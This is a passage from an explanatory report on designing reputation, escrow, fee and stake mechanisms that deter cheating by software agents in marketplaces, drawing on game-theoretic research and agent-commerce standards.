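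Zhu and colleagues report that public gossip consistently raised cooperation across eight models, even though the agents were instructed to pursue their own interests. Without messages, agents running on GPT-4o Mini gave 36 per cent of the time and those on DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat never gave. With gossip, agents gradually shut out persistent defectors. The agents also compared what they heard with their own experience, which helped them discount false messages.

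### What a record must contain

Even if every victim reports truthfully, others need enough information to interpret the report. In *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies*, Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2020) study a very large population in which players meet at random and see only each other's records. They compare records that list only a player's own actions with records that also list what the partner did each time.

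If members punish a known cheat by defecting against it, a record of only their own actions looks the same as if they had cheated an honest partner. In the running game, defecting raises a player's payoff by 1 in either case. If the mark on the record lowers later payoffs by more than 1, nobody will defect, even against cheats, so cheats go unpunished and the mark doesn't lower payoffs at all. If it lowers them by less than 1, everybody defects. Clark and colleagues prove that with such records and payoffs, everyone always defects in the only equilibrium where players strictly prefer what they are doing.

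If a player who cooperated with a defector lost more than 2 instead of 1, these simple records could support cooperation. With a loss of 1, the record also has to show what the partner did, so that others can count a defection against a cooperator as an offence and ignore a defection against a defector. Nearly everyone can then cooperate, provided that players stay a long time and recording errors are rare. The records can also be used to readmit players. In one of the equilibria, a player in bad standing returns to good standing after a fixed number of rounds of mutual defection.

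A simpler remedy is to let players decline a dealing and to record this separately from defections. Declining earns 0 in the running game, less than cooperating with an honest partner, so nobody is tempted to misuse it and it needs no penalty. A marketplace can easily offer this option, but would lose the benefit if it counted declined and undelivered jobs together in one completion rate.

A similar norm emerged in the evolutionary simulations in *Stern-Judging* (Pacheco, Santos and Chalub, 2006). Under it, individuals earn a good reputation by helping those with a good reputation or refusing to help those with a bad one. Helping someone with a bad reputation earns a bad reputation. To apply this norm, observers must know the recipient's reputation at the time, which a list of actions alone doesn't show.

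The extra information may be harder to collect. Clark and colleagues suggest that players have no reason to lie about a partner if the report cannot affect their own record. That is plausible in their model, where the population is so large that losing one partner changes nothing, but Bob's group is much smaller. And if defecting against a defector is excused, a seller who failed to deliver has a reason to claim that the buyer cheated first. Clark and colleagues leave open how a society could obtain this information reliably.

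### Logs and escrow in place of gossip

A platform can record some of this itself. Ali and Miller consider partners who sign a time-stamped notice before each dealing and file it publicly. Everyone knows that the dealing took place, so a partner who refuses to show what happened arouses suspicion. Partners who can prove the details end up disclosing them, and permanent exclusion works even when both sides can cheat. Permanent exclusion fails again if the partners can prove only that they met, because Ann and Bob would both say that all had gone well.

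Payment records often prove little more than that a client and an agent dealt with each other. A later draft of the registration standard, Ethereum's *ERC 8004*, let a client attach proof of payment to its feedback. The proof shows that money changed hands, but not whether the agent cleaned the data properly. That draft also required clients to get a signed authorisation from the agent they were rating, which gave a cheat some control over who could complain. The standard has since opened feedback to anyone, which makes ratings easier to manipulate.

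Escrow can remove the gain from cheating instead of punishing it afterwards. According to *TessPay* (2026), customers usually pay an agent before it does the work, and the paper proposes verifying the work before the agent is paid. *Agentic Settlement Protocol* (2026) describes an existing escrow contract that lets buyers reclaim their money once a time limit expires. With such a contract, the agent in the opening case would have earned nothing by failing to deliver.

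The hard part is deciding whether the work is good enough. *The Agent Economy* (2026) makes the strongest case for escrow, using the example of an agent hired to run a computation. The agent submits a cryptographic proof that it has finished, and the contract checks the proof and pays, so neither side has to trust the other. Many tasks have no such proof. For example, deciding whether someone has labelled data well often takes judgement. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan argue in *RAILS* (2026) that existing payment and escrow protocols all assume somebody has made this judgement, and that none of them makes it. They work for a company and propose their own system for making it.

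Under *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for agent jobs, the client deposits the payment, the provider submits the work, and a single evaluator releases the money or refunds it. The client may act as evaluator. If it has already received the work, it can reject good work and keep both the work and the money. Because the buyer is the one cheating in this case, the marketplace needs to hear from sellers.

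An independent evaluator avoids that conflict of interest but has to be trustworthy itself. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can approve or reject work arbitrarily, and their standard provides no way to appeal. *SoK*, a survey of security in agent commerce by Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), also treats a compromised evaluator as a new point of attack, and adds that the standard had seen only limited use by early 2026. The standard's proposers had counted an unaudited total of more than $3 million in payments between agents on one platform without escrow or verification.

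The job log supplies much of the context a record needs. It records whether the provider submitted anything, who rejected the job and, optionally, why. Crapis and colleagues recommend treating a rejection as negative or neutral for the provider, depending on who made it and why. If a job expires before any submission, the provider is probably at fault, but if it expires afterwards, the evaluator failed to act.

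But a good record helps only if the next partner sees it. The forum post *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* reports about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 blockchains and about 194,000 pieces of feedback, each confined to the registry where it was filed. Its author runs one agent on three blockchains, with a separate identity and score on each.

Someone still has to settle disputes over quality. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that contracts for high-value commitments name an arbitrator, the evidence that counts and a cancellation period, but notes that this process works only at human speed. A marketplace that handles thousands of small jobs an hour will probably have to ban some agents based on complaints nobody has examined.

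Mistaken bans are another reason to keep exclusion temporary. Suppose an honest agent in the running game has a 5 per cent chance after each round of being banned because of a false complaint. Permanent bans would reduce its expected total from 10 to about 6.9, while two-round bans would reduce it only to about 9.2. False complaints also weaken deterrence, because an agent that expects to lose its place anyway has less reason to behave well.

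## Working out what a new identity does to the threat

A ban harms an agent only while the agent still needs the banned name. Suppose agents in a marketplace trust newcomers, registration is free, and an agent can return under a new name before the next round. In the running game, the agent can defect on a trusting partner, collect 2, drop its name, and do the same to the next partner. With w at 0.9, it expects to play ten rounds and collect 20 in total, compared with 10 for an honest agent.

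The length of the ban on the old name makes no difference, because an outcast can return to the same market as a newcomer and earn 1 a round by cooperating, or 2 by cheating again. So u, what an outcast earns per round, is at least 1, and the outcast loses nothing from the ban. Catching more cheats doesn't help either, because there is no penalty for being caught.

### A defector who is always a stranger

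Feldman and Chuang (2005), in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, study the problem in a population where successful strategies spread. They use the standard letters for the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. When one player defects and the other cooperates, the defector gets T (temptation) and the cooperator gets S. Each player gets R (reward) when both cooperate and P when both defect. In the running game, T is 2, R is 1, P is 0 and S is −1.

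They begin with tit-for-tat, a strategy that cooperates at the first meeting with a partner and then copies that partner's last move. If identities are permanent, no rival strategy can invade a population of tit-for-tat players as long as w is at least both (T − R)/(T − P) and (T − R)/(R − S), a result they take from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Both fractions are 0.5 in the running game, the same threshold as for a permanent ban.

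Suppose one player defects every time and changes identity after each round. A tit-for-tat player then has no previous move to copy, so it cooperates. The defector gets T in every round, for a total of T/(1 − w), or 20, the most anyone can earn in this game. Tit-for-tat players earn R/(1 − w), or 10, from one another, so the defector's strategy spreads.

An obvious repair is to trust strangers only some of the time. Feldman and Chuang test a version of tit-for-tat that cooperates with a stranger with probability p. In the running game, a re-registering defector then has an expected payoff of 20p. But the cautious players are also strangers to one another at first. If one happens to cooperate and the other to defect, they keep copying each other's last move and take turns being exploited. Cautious players therefore earn 10p on average. At p = 0.5 the defector expects 10 and the others 5, and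 at p = 0.1 it expects 2 and they expect 1. Lowering p reduces everyone's payoff, but the defector still earns twice as much as the cautious players until p reaches 0, when nobody earns anything. Feldman and Chuang prove that the defector comes out ahead for every p above 0, whatever the value of w.

Cautious cooperators can win the market back as a cluster whose members mostly deal with one another, but not one at a time, because a lone cooperator loses by cooperating with defectors. With the running game's payoffs, more than half of the members' dealings have to be inside the cluster.

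### The price at which re-registration stops paying

The picture changes if an identity costs something. Let everyone pay C for a first identity and again for each replacement. An honest player pays once and earns R/(1 − w) − C. A defector who re-registers every round pays every time and earns (T − C)/(1 − w). Honesty pays better if

C > (T − R)/w

In the running game the threshold is 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Defecting gains the player an extra 1 now, and the player pays for a new identity in the next round, which it has a 90 per cent chance of reaching. The threshold is the same if the first identity is free and only replacements cost money.

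So a fairly small cost, a little more than an honest agent earns in one round, is enough. The table gives expected totals when every agent also pays for its first identity.

| Identity cost | Honest player | Defects and re-registers every round | Defects and keeps its name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 8.5 | 5 | 0.5 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | −5 | −0.5 |

The last two columns help answer how often a defector should change its name, a question Feldman and Chuang treat separately. A defector that keeps an exposed name earns P in the next round, and one that replaces it earns T − C. The defector should therefore re-register every round if C is below T − P, which is 2 here, and never if C is above 2. No intermediate schedule, such as a new name every third round, does better than the better of these two.

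Between 1.11 and 2, a player who has already defected will buy a new name, although it would have earned more by staying honest. In that range, many agents that cheated by mistake or were banned by mistake could re-register even though the marketplace's rule deters deliberate cheating, so the marketplace could not judge whether the rule works by counting returned cheats.

The identity cost also limits how much a ban can hurt. If C is 1.5, a cheat can escape any ban by paying that amount in the next round, an expected loss of 1.35. A one-round ban costs it only 0.9, so it waits. A two-round ban would cost it 1.71, so it buys a new identity instead. It would do the same under any longer ban, so every ban of two rounds or more carries the same penalty of 1.35. For a permanent ban to cost the full 9, the identity cost would have to be 10, which is everything an honest agent expects to earn.

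Imperfect detection raises the minimum C. If victims report only half of all defections, the cheat has to replace its name half as often, so C must be at least 2.22 instead of 1.11.

### Judging by reputation

Tit-for-tat is a form of direct reciprocity. Feldman and Chuang also model indirect reciprocity, using the same kind of game as Zhu and colleagues. Players are matched at random, and one player in each pair can give up c to provide the other with a larger benefit b. A player's score is good if it helped the last time it had the choice and bad if it refused. Discriminators, who judge by reputation, help players with a good score, refuse those with a bad one, and help strangers with probability p. Others know a discriminator's score with probability q. The re-registering defectors never help and never have a score.

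Discriminators can win this contest, but only if p, the probability that a stranger gets help, is below one half. A defector is always a stranger, so it gets help with probability p, while a discriminator with a known score gets help only if the score is good. Having a record is therefore an advantage only if the share of discriminators with good scores is higher than p. Feldman and Chuang start that share at one half, and it then drifts towards p because a discriminator who refuses a stranger gets a bad score. If p is below one half, the share stays above p as it falls. If p is one half or more, the share never rises above p, and a defector with no record does at least as well as a discriminator with one, without ever giving up anything to help others.

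Trusting strangers less than half the time is necessary but far from sufficient, because discriminators also have to make up what they lose by helping strangers. In the running game, helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. If w is 0.9 and nine-tenths of the population are discriminators, Feldman and Chuang's formula requires p to be below about 0.14 when others know nine scores in ten, and below about 0.04 when they know only half.

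That much suspicion lowers payoffs even after the defectors have gone. The average payoff is then p(b − c)/2, so a population that trusts 14 per cent of strangers gets 14 per cent of what it would get by trusting all of them. Longer stays strengthen cooperation when identities are fixed, but they don't help when defectors can re-register. A re-registering defector gets the same reception in every round, rather than a worse one as its reputation falls, and the discriminators' advantage fades as their share of good scores approaches p.

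Feldman and Chuang point out that the figure of one half depends on the starting scores. If everyone begins with a bad score, defectors always win, and if everyone begins with a good one, discriminators can win with p above one half. The scoring rule also counts refusing a cheat as an offence, a flaw that Clark and colleagues found in records of a player's own actions. A rule that excused justified refusals would probably let discriminators trust more strangers, but the defector would still get p, so some penalty for being new would remain.

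### Punishing everyone instead

Friedman and Resnick analyse the same failure among players with foresight, using the running game's payoffs. They start with a "localized punishment strategy", in which players cooperate with newcomers and with veterans who followed the strategy in the previous round, and defect for one round against a veteran who broke it. The offender is supposed to cooperate during that round and take −1, the same penance as in the model of Ali and colleagues. One round is again enough to deter defection.

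With fixed identities, the strategy also tolerates mistakes. Suppose each player has a small chance ε of doing the opposite of what it intended, because it pressed the wrong key or lost its connection. Friedman and Resnick prove that the average payoff per round stays above 1 − 2ε as long as ε is below 10 per cent and turnover is below 30 per cent. If one move in a hundred goes wrong, the population loses at most 2 per cent. The strategy punishes only the player who slipped, and the punishment ends after one round.

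This punishment fails when new identities are free. It is attached to a name, so a defector can return under a new one as a newcomer, whom the strategy tells everyone to trust. The defector then gets a payoff of 2 again instead of −1.

If the group can't identify the guilty player, it can still punish everybody. Under the public grim trigger, all players cooperate until anyone defects, and then they all defect permanently. Returning under a new name doesn't help the cheat, because everyone defects against it anyway. The cheat loses as much as it would under a permanent ban with fixed identities, so in theory nobody cheats, and the group cooperates fully even though new identities are free and newcomers are trusted.

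Under this arrangement, a single defection ends cooperation, and everyone earns 0 from then on. In a market of 100 players who each make a mistake once in a hundred moves, the chance that somebody defects by accident in the first round is 63 per cent. If they make a mistake once in a thousand moves, cooperation lasts for about ten rounds. Friedman and Resnick therefore put the long-run average payoff at 0 for any positive rate of mistakes. A malicious player can do the same damage on purpose. Friedman and Resnick doubt that a society one person could bring down would survive for long, since somebody would do it for fun. In a commercial market, a competing platform would also have a financial motive.

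A softer rule would have everyone defect for a fixed number of rounds and then start again. This works for small groups that rarely make mistakes. In a large group, somebody slips in almost every round, so the punishment comes whether or not any particular player cheats. If 1,000 players each make a mistake once in a hundred moves, a would-be cheater's 999 opponents all get through a round without a mistake only about once in 23,000 rounds. Only in those rounds would the cheater's own defection set off the punishment. In all the others, it gains the extra 1 and the punishment would have come anyway.

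A related scheme works without names. Kandori and the economist Glenn Ellison showed that players who never recognise one another can sustain cooperation by contagion, where anyone who meets a defector starts defecting too, until defection spreads back to the player who began it. Ellison warned that a single "crazy" player who always defected would defeat the scheme. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020) prove a version of this in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*. If every player has some fixed chance of being a type that always defects, then in a large enough anonymous population almost everyone defects almost all the time, however patient the others are.

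Sugaya and Wolitzky argue that when a normal player starts defecting every round, the population looks exactly as it would with one more habitual defector. If the group expects about 100 habitual defectors, 101 is nearly as likely as 100. By their formula, the switch changes the probability of any collective response by at most about 4 percentage points, so the player gives up almost nothing by defecting. Publishing the total number of defections would not help, because one more defector barely changes it.

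The theorem applies only where nobody can tell players apart. In a marketplace with free registration, honest agents still have a reason to keep their names if a good record brings better treatment than an empty one. Friedman and Resnick build on this by having newcomers accept worse treatment until they build a good record.

### A thousand partners before the first report

A threshold of 1.11 assumes that a cheat defrauds one partner per identity. A software agent can deal with many partners at once, and all of them may see a clean record until the first report arrives. The following calculation is original to this report and extends Feldman and Chuang's condition. Suppose that an agent can defect on N partners in one round before any report spreads, and then needs a new name.

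If honest agents also serve N partners a round, the agent gains T − R from each, and the condition becomes

C > N(T − R)/w

For N = 1 this is 1.11, as before, and for N = 1,000 it is about 1,111. An honest agent of that size can afford it, because it expects to earn 10,000.

But a cheat can accept more work than an honest agent could, since it does none of it. If an honest agent has the capacity for one job a round and a cheat takes payment for N, the cheat gains NT − R, and the condition is

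C > (NT − R)/w

| Partners before the first report (N) | Cost needed if honest agents also serve N | Cost needed if honest agents serve one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 5.56 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,111 | 2,221 |

In the last column, an honest agent expects to earn 10 in its whole time on the market. With five partners, the necessary cost takes all of it, and with a thousand, no honest agent of this kind would register. Fixed identities would not deter defection with a thousand partners either, because a permanent ban takes away 9, whereas a thousand simultaneous defections bring 1,999 more than an honest round.

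The marketplace would do better to reduce N. It could limit a new account to one open job until the customer has confirmed delivery. A cheat could still register a thousand accounts, but it would have to pay for each one and could steal only 2 with it. If an identity cost just over 2, every throwaway account would lose money, and an honest agent would keep almost 8 of its expected 10. Customers would have to confirm or complain promptly, or honest newcomers would spend their time waiting.

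N also depends on how fast reports travel. An agent that closes one deal a second reaches a thousand partners in about 17 minutes. *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies* (Sirur and Muller, 2022) simulated 400 users who told their contacts what they knew about a single attacker. A slow attacker managed about as many cheats as it would have if news travelled instantly. The number rose steeply once the attacker acted about as often as all the users together exchanged messages, then levelled off when it had few trusting users left to cheat. The most successful attackers completed all their honest deals first, waited for the good news to spread, and only then began to cheat.

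In an earlier mathematical paper, *The Reputation Lag Attack*, the same two researchers proved that this order is best for an attacker if users weigh old and new behaviour equally. They also proved that faster communication among users hurts the attacker on average. Users in their model have to accept someone with no history, because otherwise nobody could enter, and this also lets cheats return under new identities. Sirur and Muller discuss an older simulated marketplace in which sellers who cheated and came back under new accounts did better than sellers who exploited slow reports. They argue that the returning sellers were also exploiting slow reports, since buyers in that simulation learned only after a delay that they had been cheated. If so, a faster complaints system would reduce the profit from re-registration even where new names stay free.

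Gatta and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about size by a different argument. In their model, the gain from cheating grows with reputation, but the cost of starting again is fixed. In their baseline example, an honest agent earns a fee of 6 per cent of the business that customers entrust to it, and a dishonest one can take 70 per cent of that business, once. If the agent values next period's income at 90 per cent of this period's, its future fees are worth 60 per cent of one period's business, less than the 70 per cent it could steal today. The fixed cost of a restart outweighs the difference only for small agents. When reputations change slowly, their formula implies that cheating is profitable for agents above about 45 per cent of the largest volume an agent can attract. If the agent values next period's income at 95 per cent of this period's, the fees are worth 120 per cent of one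 period's business, and a better reputation makes it more reluctant to cheat.

Gatta and colleagues also find that a cheater may prefer its old name to a new one. If a bad rating only lowers an average over a long record, the cheater keeps most of its business. In their numerical results, cheating is generally worthwhile in fewer cases when the cheater must start again with no reputation. A marketplace that responds to theft with a one-star review may therefore penalize the cheater less than re-registering would.

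Public registries for agents currently offer neither a high C nor a low N. The survey *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) describes registration under ERC-8004 as cheap and open to anyone, and concludes that an entry proves only that a record exists. *AgentValve* (2026) adds that the standard does not limit how much money a buyer can risk with one agent based on its score. An agent with a good score could take payment from any number of buyers at once and cheaply register a new name.

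## Charging for new identities: dues, fees and stakes

A marketplace that cannot recognise a returning cheat can still make returning under a new identity less attractive. It can let established members treat newcomers badly until the newcomers have a record, which is known as paying dues. It can also charge an entry fee for each identity, or take a deposit, called a stake, which an agent recovers when it leaves but forfeits if it cheats. Dues and fees fall on every newcomer, honest or not. With a stake, an honest agent loses only the use of its money until it leaves, but somebody has to decide who has cheated.

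### Dues

In Friedman and Resnick's version, veterans collect the dues by defecting against newcomers. Two veterans in good standing cooperate with each other, and so do two newcomers. When a veteran meets a newcomer, the newcomer cooperates and the veteran defects with probability q. A public random signal determines whether veterans collect dues in each round, so nobody can pass off an ordinary defection as dues. If a player breaks these rules, others always defect against its old identity, and its best option is to return as a newcomer and face the dues again.

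How large does q have to be? Suppose a veteran defects when it should have cooperated. It gains 1. With probability 1 − α it is still active in the next round, now as a newcomer. If it then meets a veteran, which happens with probability 1 − α in a large population, it gets −1 instead of 1 whenever veterans are collecting, a loss of 2. If it meets another newcomer, it gets 1 instead of the 2 it could have taken as a veteran, a loss of 1. Its expected loss is

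(1 − α) × q × [2(1 − α) + α] = q(1 − α)(2 − α)

This has to be at least 1, so the smallest q that deters is

q = 1/((1 − α)(2 − α))

Society loses 1 each time a veteran defects on a newcomer, because the two get 2 and −1, for a total of 1 instead of the 2 they would have shared by cooperating. In any round, a share α(1 − α) of the players are veterans facing a newcomer, and a fraction q of these veterans defect, so the average loss per player is α/(2 − α).

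| Turnover (α) | Average stay in rounds | Chance that a veteran defects on a newcomer | Share of the gains from cooperation lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.54 | 2.6% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.58 | 5% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.69 | 11% |
| 0.38 | 2.6 | 1.00 | 23% |

With α at 0.1, a newcomer expects about −0.05 in its first round, while a veteran expects 1.06. The difference of 1.11 is exactly the identity cost that makes re-registration unprofitable in the running game. An honest player later recovers about half of its dues by collecting from other newcomers, so its expected total is 9.47 instead of 10.

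The rule needs no one to hold funds or settle disputes, and veterans willingly collect the dues because they gain by defecting. Friedman and Resnick give several examples of similar practices that arose on their own. New sellers on eBay accepted lower prices, and new buyers waited for their cheques to clear before the seller posted the goods. When people traded Magic cards by post, the trader without a reputation had to send first and hope that the other would reciprocate. An agent with no record could likewise deliver its first few jobs before being paid, or do them at a discount. A discount is better because the customer gains whatever the agent gives up.

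Punishing newcomers who have done nothing wrong seems unfair, so Friedman and Resnick looked for a way to avoid it. They proved that no equilibrium brings significantly more cooperation than dues do if turnover is below 30 per cent, players occasionally make mistakes and the population is large.

The proof has two parts. First, veterans must on average expect high enough payoffs, compared with newcomers, to keep them from cheating and starting again. Second, the least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to defect on newcomers, because the veteran keeps part of what the newcomer loses. If newcomers had to defect on each other instead, nobody would gain.

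In a large group, collecting dues only after a round in which somebody broke the rules would hardly ever spare newcomers, because somebody breaks them in almost every round. Raising the dues in proportion to the number of defections fails because one player's defection hardly changes the total, which is also why collective punishment fails in general.

Friedman and Resnick also conclude that slow starts, in which newcomers play for low stakes until they have a reputation, waste more than dues that pass from newcomers to veterans. By that reasoning, a marketplace should have newcomers work at a discount rather than limit them to tiny jobs. But their game fixes the gain from a defection. If a new agent could take payment from a thousand customers at once, no plausible discount would deter it from defecting, and a cap on open jobs would be justified despite the waste.

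Dues suit populations whose members stay for a long time. The table shows that the losses from dues grow as stays get shorter. Above a turnover of about 38 per cent, a single round of dues cannot deter cheating even if every veteran defects on every newcomer. Operators create this kind of turnover when they start an agent under a new identity for each job and shut it down afterwards. Most agents on public registries may already count as newcomers. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), most of the useful evidence on the ERC-8004 registry concerns a small group of agents.

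At the other extreme, when players stay for a very long time, the loss from dues shrinks towards zero. This result depends on records that players can abandon but not edit. In *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025), players have some control over what their records contain, and average cooperation stays below the maximum by a fixed margin in every equilibrium, however patient or long-lived the players are.

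### Entry fees

Selling identities avoids the waste of dues. In the running game, a fee of a little over 1.11 for each identity deters re-registration, so veterans can trust newcomers from the first round. Friedman and Resnick consider dividing each round's fees among the players who were active in the previous round. The average player would get back what it paid, so the population would lose nothing, compared with 5 per cent under dues. A slow registration process would also deter cheats, but the time spent on it would be wasted.

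Players may stay just to collect the refund, and those who expect to leave early know they will not recover their fee. Both problems look worse for software agents, because an idle agent costs almost nothing to keep registered and an agent built for one job has no time to earn a refund. The marketplace could instead keep the money or give it to charity, but then some honest players will decide joining is not worth the fee.

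Unequal wealth is the more serious objection. Friedman and Resnick let players differ in how much they care about money, so that a fee F feels like a loss of λF. In their example, α is 0.1, and λ is 1 for poor players and 0.01 for rich ones. A rich player will re-register after every defection unless 0.01 × F is at least 1.11, which requires a fee of at least 111. A poor player expects to earn 10 in its whole time in the game, so it will not pay more than that. To a rich player, a fee of 10 feels like a loss of only 0.1, much less than the extra 1 it gains by defecting.

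A single fee can deter the rich and still admit the poor only if the poor care about money at most nine times as much as the rich do (10/1.11). A marketplace that does not know who the rich are cannot charge them more. Friedman and Resnick note that if some players have much more to gain from the game than others, dues also drive away those with the least to gain while failing to deter those with the most. Among agents, the gap between a hobbyist's translation service and a firm that handles other people's investments could easily be more than ninefold.

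A fee does have one advantage over a deposit, as they note in a footnote. Everyone pays it, so nobody has to judge whether a player has misbehaved.

### A small charge in the laboratory

Kamei, in *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*, tested how people behave when they can shed their identity, either free or for a charge. At the University of Michigan in 2014, 236 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in groups of four. They were paired at random in each round, and after every round the game had a 95 per cent chance of continuing. If both players in a pair cooperated, each got 25 points, and if both defected, each got 10. If only one defected, the defector got 30 and the cooperator got 5. Each participant played five games, with entirely new group members each time.

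Each player had an identification number and, in some sessions, chose before each round whether to show it. If a player hid it, their partner learned only that they were facing one of the other three players, and the player's action that round was not added to their record. Hiding was free in some of these sessions and cost 2 points in others, or 40 per cent of the 5 points that a player gained by defecting on a cooperator. In some sessions the whole group could see a player's record, and in others only that player's past partners could.

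The table gives the share of choices that were cooperative, from an earlier version of the paper, *Endogenous Reputation Formation* (Kamei, 2015).

| Who sees the record | Hiding impossible | Hiding free | Hiding costs 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past partners only | 61.6% | 29.7% | 67.0% |
| Whole group | 76.0% | 57.4% | 72.9% |

When nobody had a visible identity, people cooperated 33.4 per cent of the time. So when only past partners could see the record, letting people hide for free left the group no better off than complete anonymity.

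When hiding was free, participants hid in 39.5 per cent of rounds if only past partners saw the record and in 30.0 per cent if the whole group did. Charging for it cut these figures to 3.3 and 2.9 per cent. Those who hid seldom cooperated, doing so 4.9 per cent of the time when hiding was free and only partners saw the record. When the whole group saw the record, participants gradually learned to hide less even though hiding was free, and by the last two games they hid in little more than 10 per cent of rounds.

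The effect is surprisingly large for such a low charge. If partners had trusted a hidden player as much as an honest newcomer, only a charge above 5 points, the whole gain from defecting, would have made hiding and defecting unprofitable. But partners could see when a player was hiding, and they were much less willing to cooperate with that player. They would have no such sign that an agent had registered again. Participants could also return to their old number in the next round, with its good record intact. The experiment therefore resembles occasional anonymous trading more than replacing an identity, and it doesn't show that a charge of 40 per cent of the gain would be enough in a marketplace.

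It is also unclear why the charge worked, since in theory full cooperation and universal defection were both equilibria with or without it. Kamei suggests that people find an option especially tempting when it costs nothing, as shoppers do with free goods. An agent that only compares 2 points with 5 might not react that way. The experiment also could not show whom a charge keeps out, because all the participants were already in the game. Kamei warns that a fee might discourage enough newcomers to cancel its benefits.

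### Reputation as something to steal

A stake costs honest agents less than a fee because they get it back. In the running game, a stake slightly above 1 would deter a cheat who was certain to forfeit it. But a stake does not solve the problem of unequal wealth. To deter the rich players in Friedman and Resnick's example, it would have to exceed 100. If a poor player had to borrow that sum at 1 per cent a round, the interest would take everything it earned.

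The stake that Gatta and colleagues study instead grows with the agent's business. This follows from how they model reputation. The reputation level measures how good an agent's ratings are, and reputation maturity measures how much evidence supports them. Both run from 0 to 1, and together they determine how much business customers give the agent. In the numerical examples, the volume of business is the square root of the product of level and maturity, so an agent with perfect ratings but a maturity of only 0.04 attracts a fifth of the business it would attract with a long record.

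An honest agent earns its fee and chooses in each period how much to spend on quality. Good work improves its ratings, which raises volume later but not immediately. The agent can instead make a one-shot deviation, in which it takes a large part of the money it holds, forfeits its stake, pays a fixed cost to restart and continues from a worse position.

How much a thief loses depends on the name it uses afterwards. Suppose its level and maturity are both 0.9 and each period's rating counts for a tenth of the score. If the thief keeps its name and gets the worst possible rating, its level falls to 0.81, its maturity is unchanged, and it loses only about 5 per cent of its business. If it takes a new name, it starts with a level and maturity of 0.01 and loses almost all its business. A marketplace that discovers a theft should therefore cancel the thief's whole record rather than add one bad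 rating to it.

A better reputation pulls the agent in both directions. It brings more business, and hence more fees to look forward to, but it also puts more money within reach today. Which side wins depends on how the amounts compare for each unit of business. Let θ be the share that a thief can take, f the fee, s the stake as a share of business, and a what the agent gives up per period by locking away one unit of money. Let β be the value it puts on next period's income relative to this period's. When reputations change slowly, a better reputation makes theft more tempting if

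θ − s > (f − as)/(1 − β)

The left side is what the thief keeps after losing its stake, and the right side is the value of all the fees an honest agent will earn, minus the cost of the locked money. With the baseline values (θ = 0.7 and f = 0.06), β = 0.9 and no stake, the left side is 0.7 and the right side is 0.6. If a = 0.03, a stake of 20 per cent makes the right side larger, at 0.54 compared with 0.5 on the left.

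### How large a stake

The simplest way to set a stake is to assume that agents think only of the present period. Gatta and colleagues call the result the myopic threshold:

s = (θ − f − r/v)/(1 − a)

Here r is the fixed cost of starting again and v is the largest volume of business an agent can have. With r at 0.05, v at 1 and the other values as before, s is 0.59/0.97, or about 61 per cent. An agent entrusted with 100 would have to deposit 61. If it stole, it would take 70, lose 61 and pay 5 to start again, which leaves 4. If it stayed honest, it would earn 6 in fees and give up nearly 2 on the locked deposit, which also leaves 4.

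The required stake rate rises with an agent's size because of the fixed cost of restarting. For an agent with a quarter of the largest volume, a restart costs as much as a fifth of its business, and a stake of 45 per cent is enough. An entry fee is also a fixed cost, so it deters agents less as they grow.

The threshold is cautious, because it ignores the future income that a thief throws away. For the limiting case in which reputations hardly change, the paper gives an exact condition that includes that income. With the values above, it yields these minimum stakes for an agent of the largest size:

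| Value put on next period's income (β) | Stake needed, as a share of business |
|---|---|
| 0 | 61% |
| 0.5 | 56% |
| 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 8% |
| 0.95 | None |

The required stake depends heavily on how long whoever decides whether to defect expects to stay in the marketplace. If the operator decides and plans to stay, a small deposit or none may be enough. If the agent decides and expects to be shut down after a few jobs, the stake must be close to the myopic threshold. A designer who doesn't know which case applies has to choose from a wide range of stakes, and setting the stake too low leaves customers exposed to defection.

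The low figures are also somewhat optimistic because they assume the limiting case, in which an honest agent spends nothing on quality because nothing it does alters its reputation. Honest agents normally have to spend something on their work, which makes theft relatively more attractive.

Gatta and colleagues solved the full problem on a computer to see how far the simple conditions hold. They divided the range of possible reputations into a 300 by 300 grid and calculated the share of cells in which an agent would do better to steal. That share generally fell as the stake rose and as agents gave more weight to the future. When reputations changed very slowly, the boundary between honesty and theft almost coincided with the one the formula predicts. As the weight of each new rating rose from 0.1 per cent to 20 per cent, the gap between the two boundaries grew, and a better reputation increased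 the temptation to steal in some parts of the grid and reduced it in others. A marketplace whose scores respond quickly to recent ratings would need to solve the full problem for itself.

Raising the stake can make theft more tempting for agents with a lot of business, because an honest agent bears the cost of locked money in every period, while a thief forfeits the deposit once. Suppose locking up one unit costs a = 0.05 a period and the discount factor β is 0.975. Locking up one more unit permanently then costs an honest agent the equivalent of 2 today, twice what a thief would lose by forfeiting it. In the limiting case, the higher stake never leads these agents to steal, because they have so much honest income ahead of them. The proof assumes that the cost of the stake does not exceed the fee. If it did, honest agents would work at a loss, and Gatta and colleagues leave open whether a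 stake that large would increase cheating.

The stake also affects how well honest agents work. Locking up money makes each unit of business less profitable, so an agent has less reason to spend on quality to attract more business. Gatta and colleagues prove that an agent's best level of effort never rises with the stake, and can fall. They recommend the smallest stake that prevents theft, and suggest paying interest on deposits or accepting assets with few other uses. However, such assets may be worth little when they are forfeited.

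A marketplace can also limit how much an agent can steal. If having customers pay in instalments cut that amount from 70 per cent of the business to 20, the myopic threshold would fall from 61 per cent to about 9.

### Who decides that a stake is forfeit

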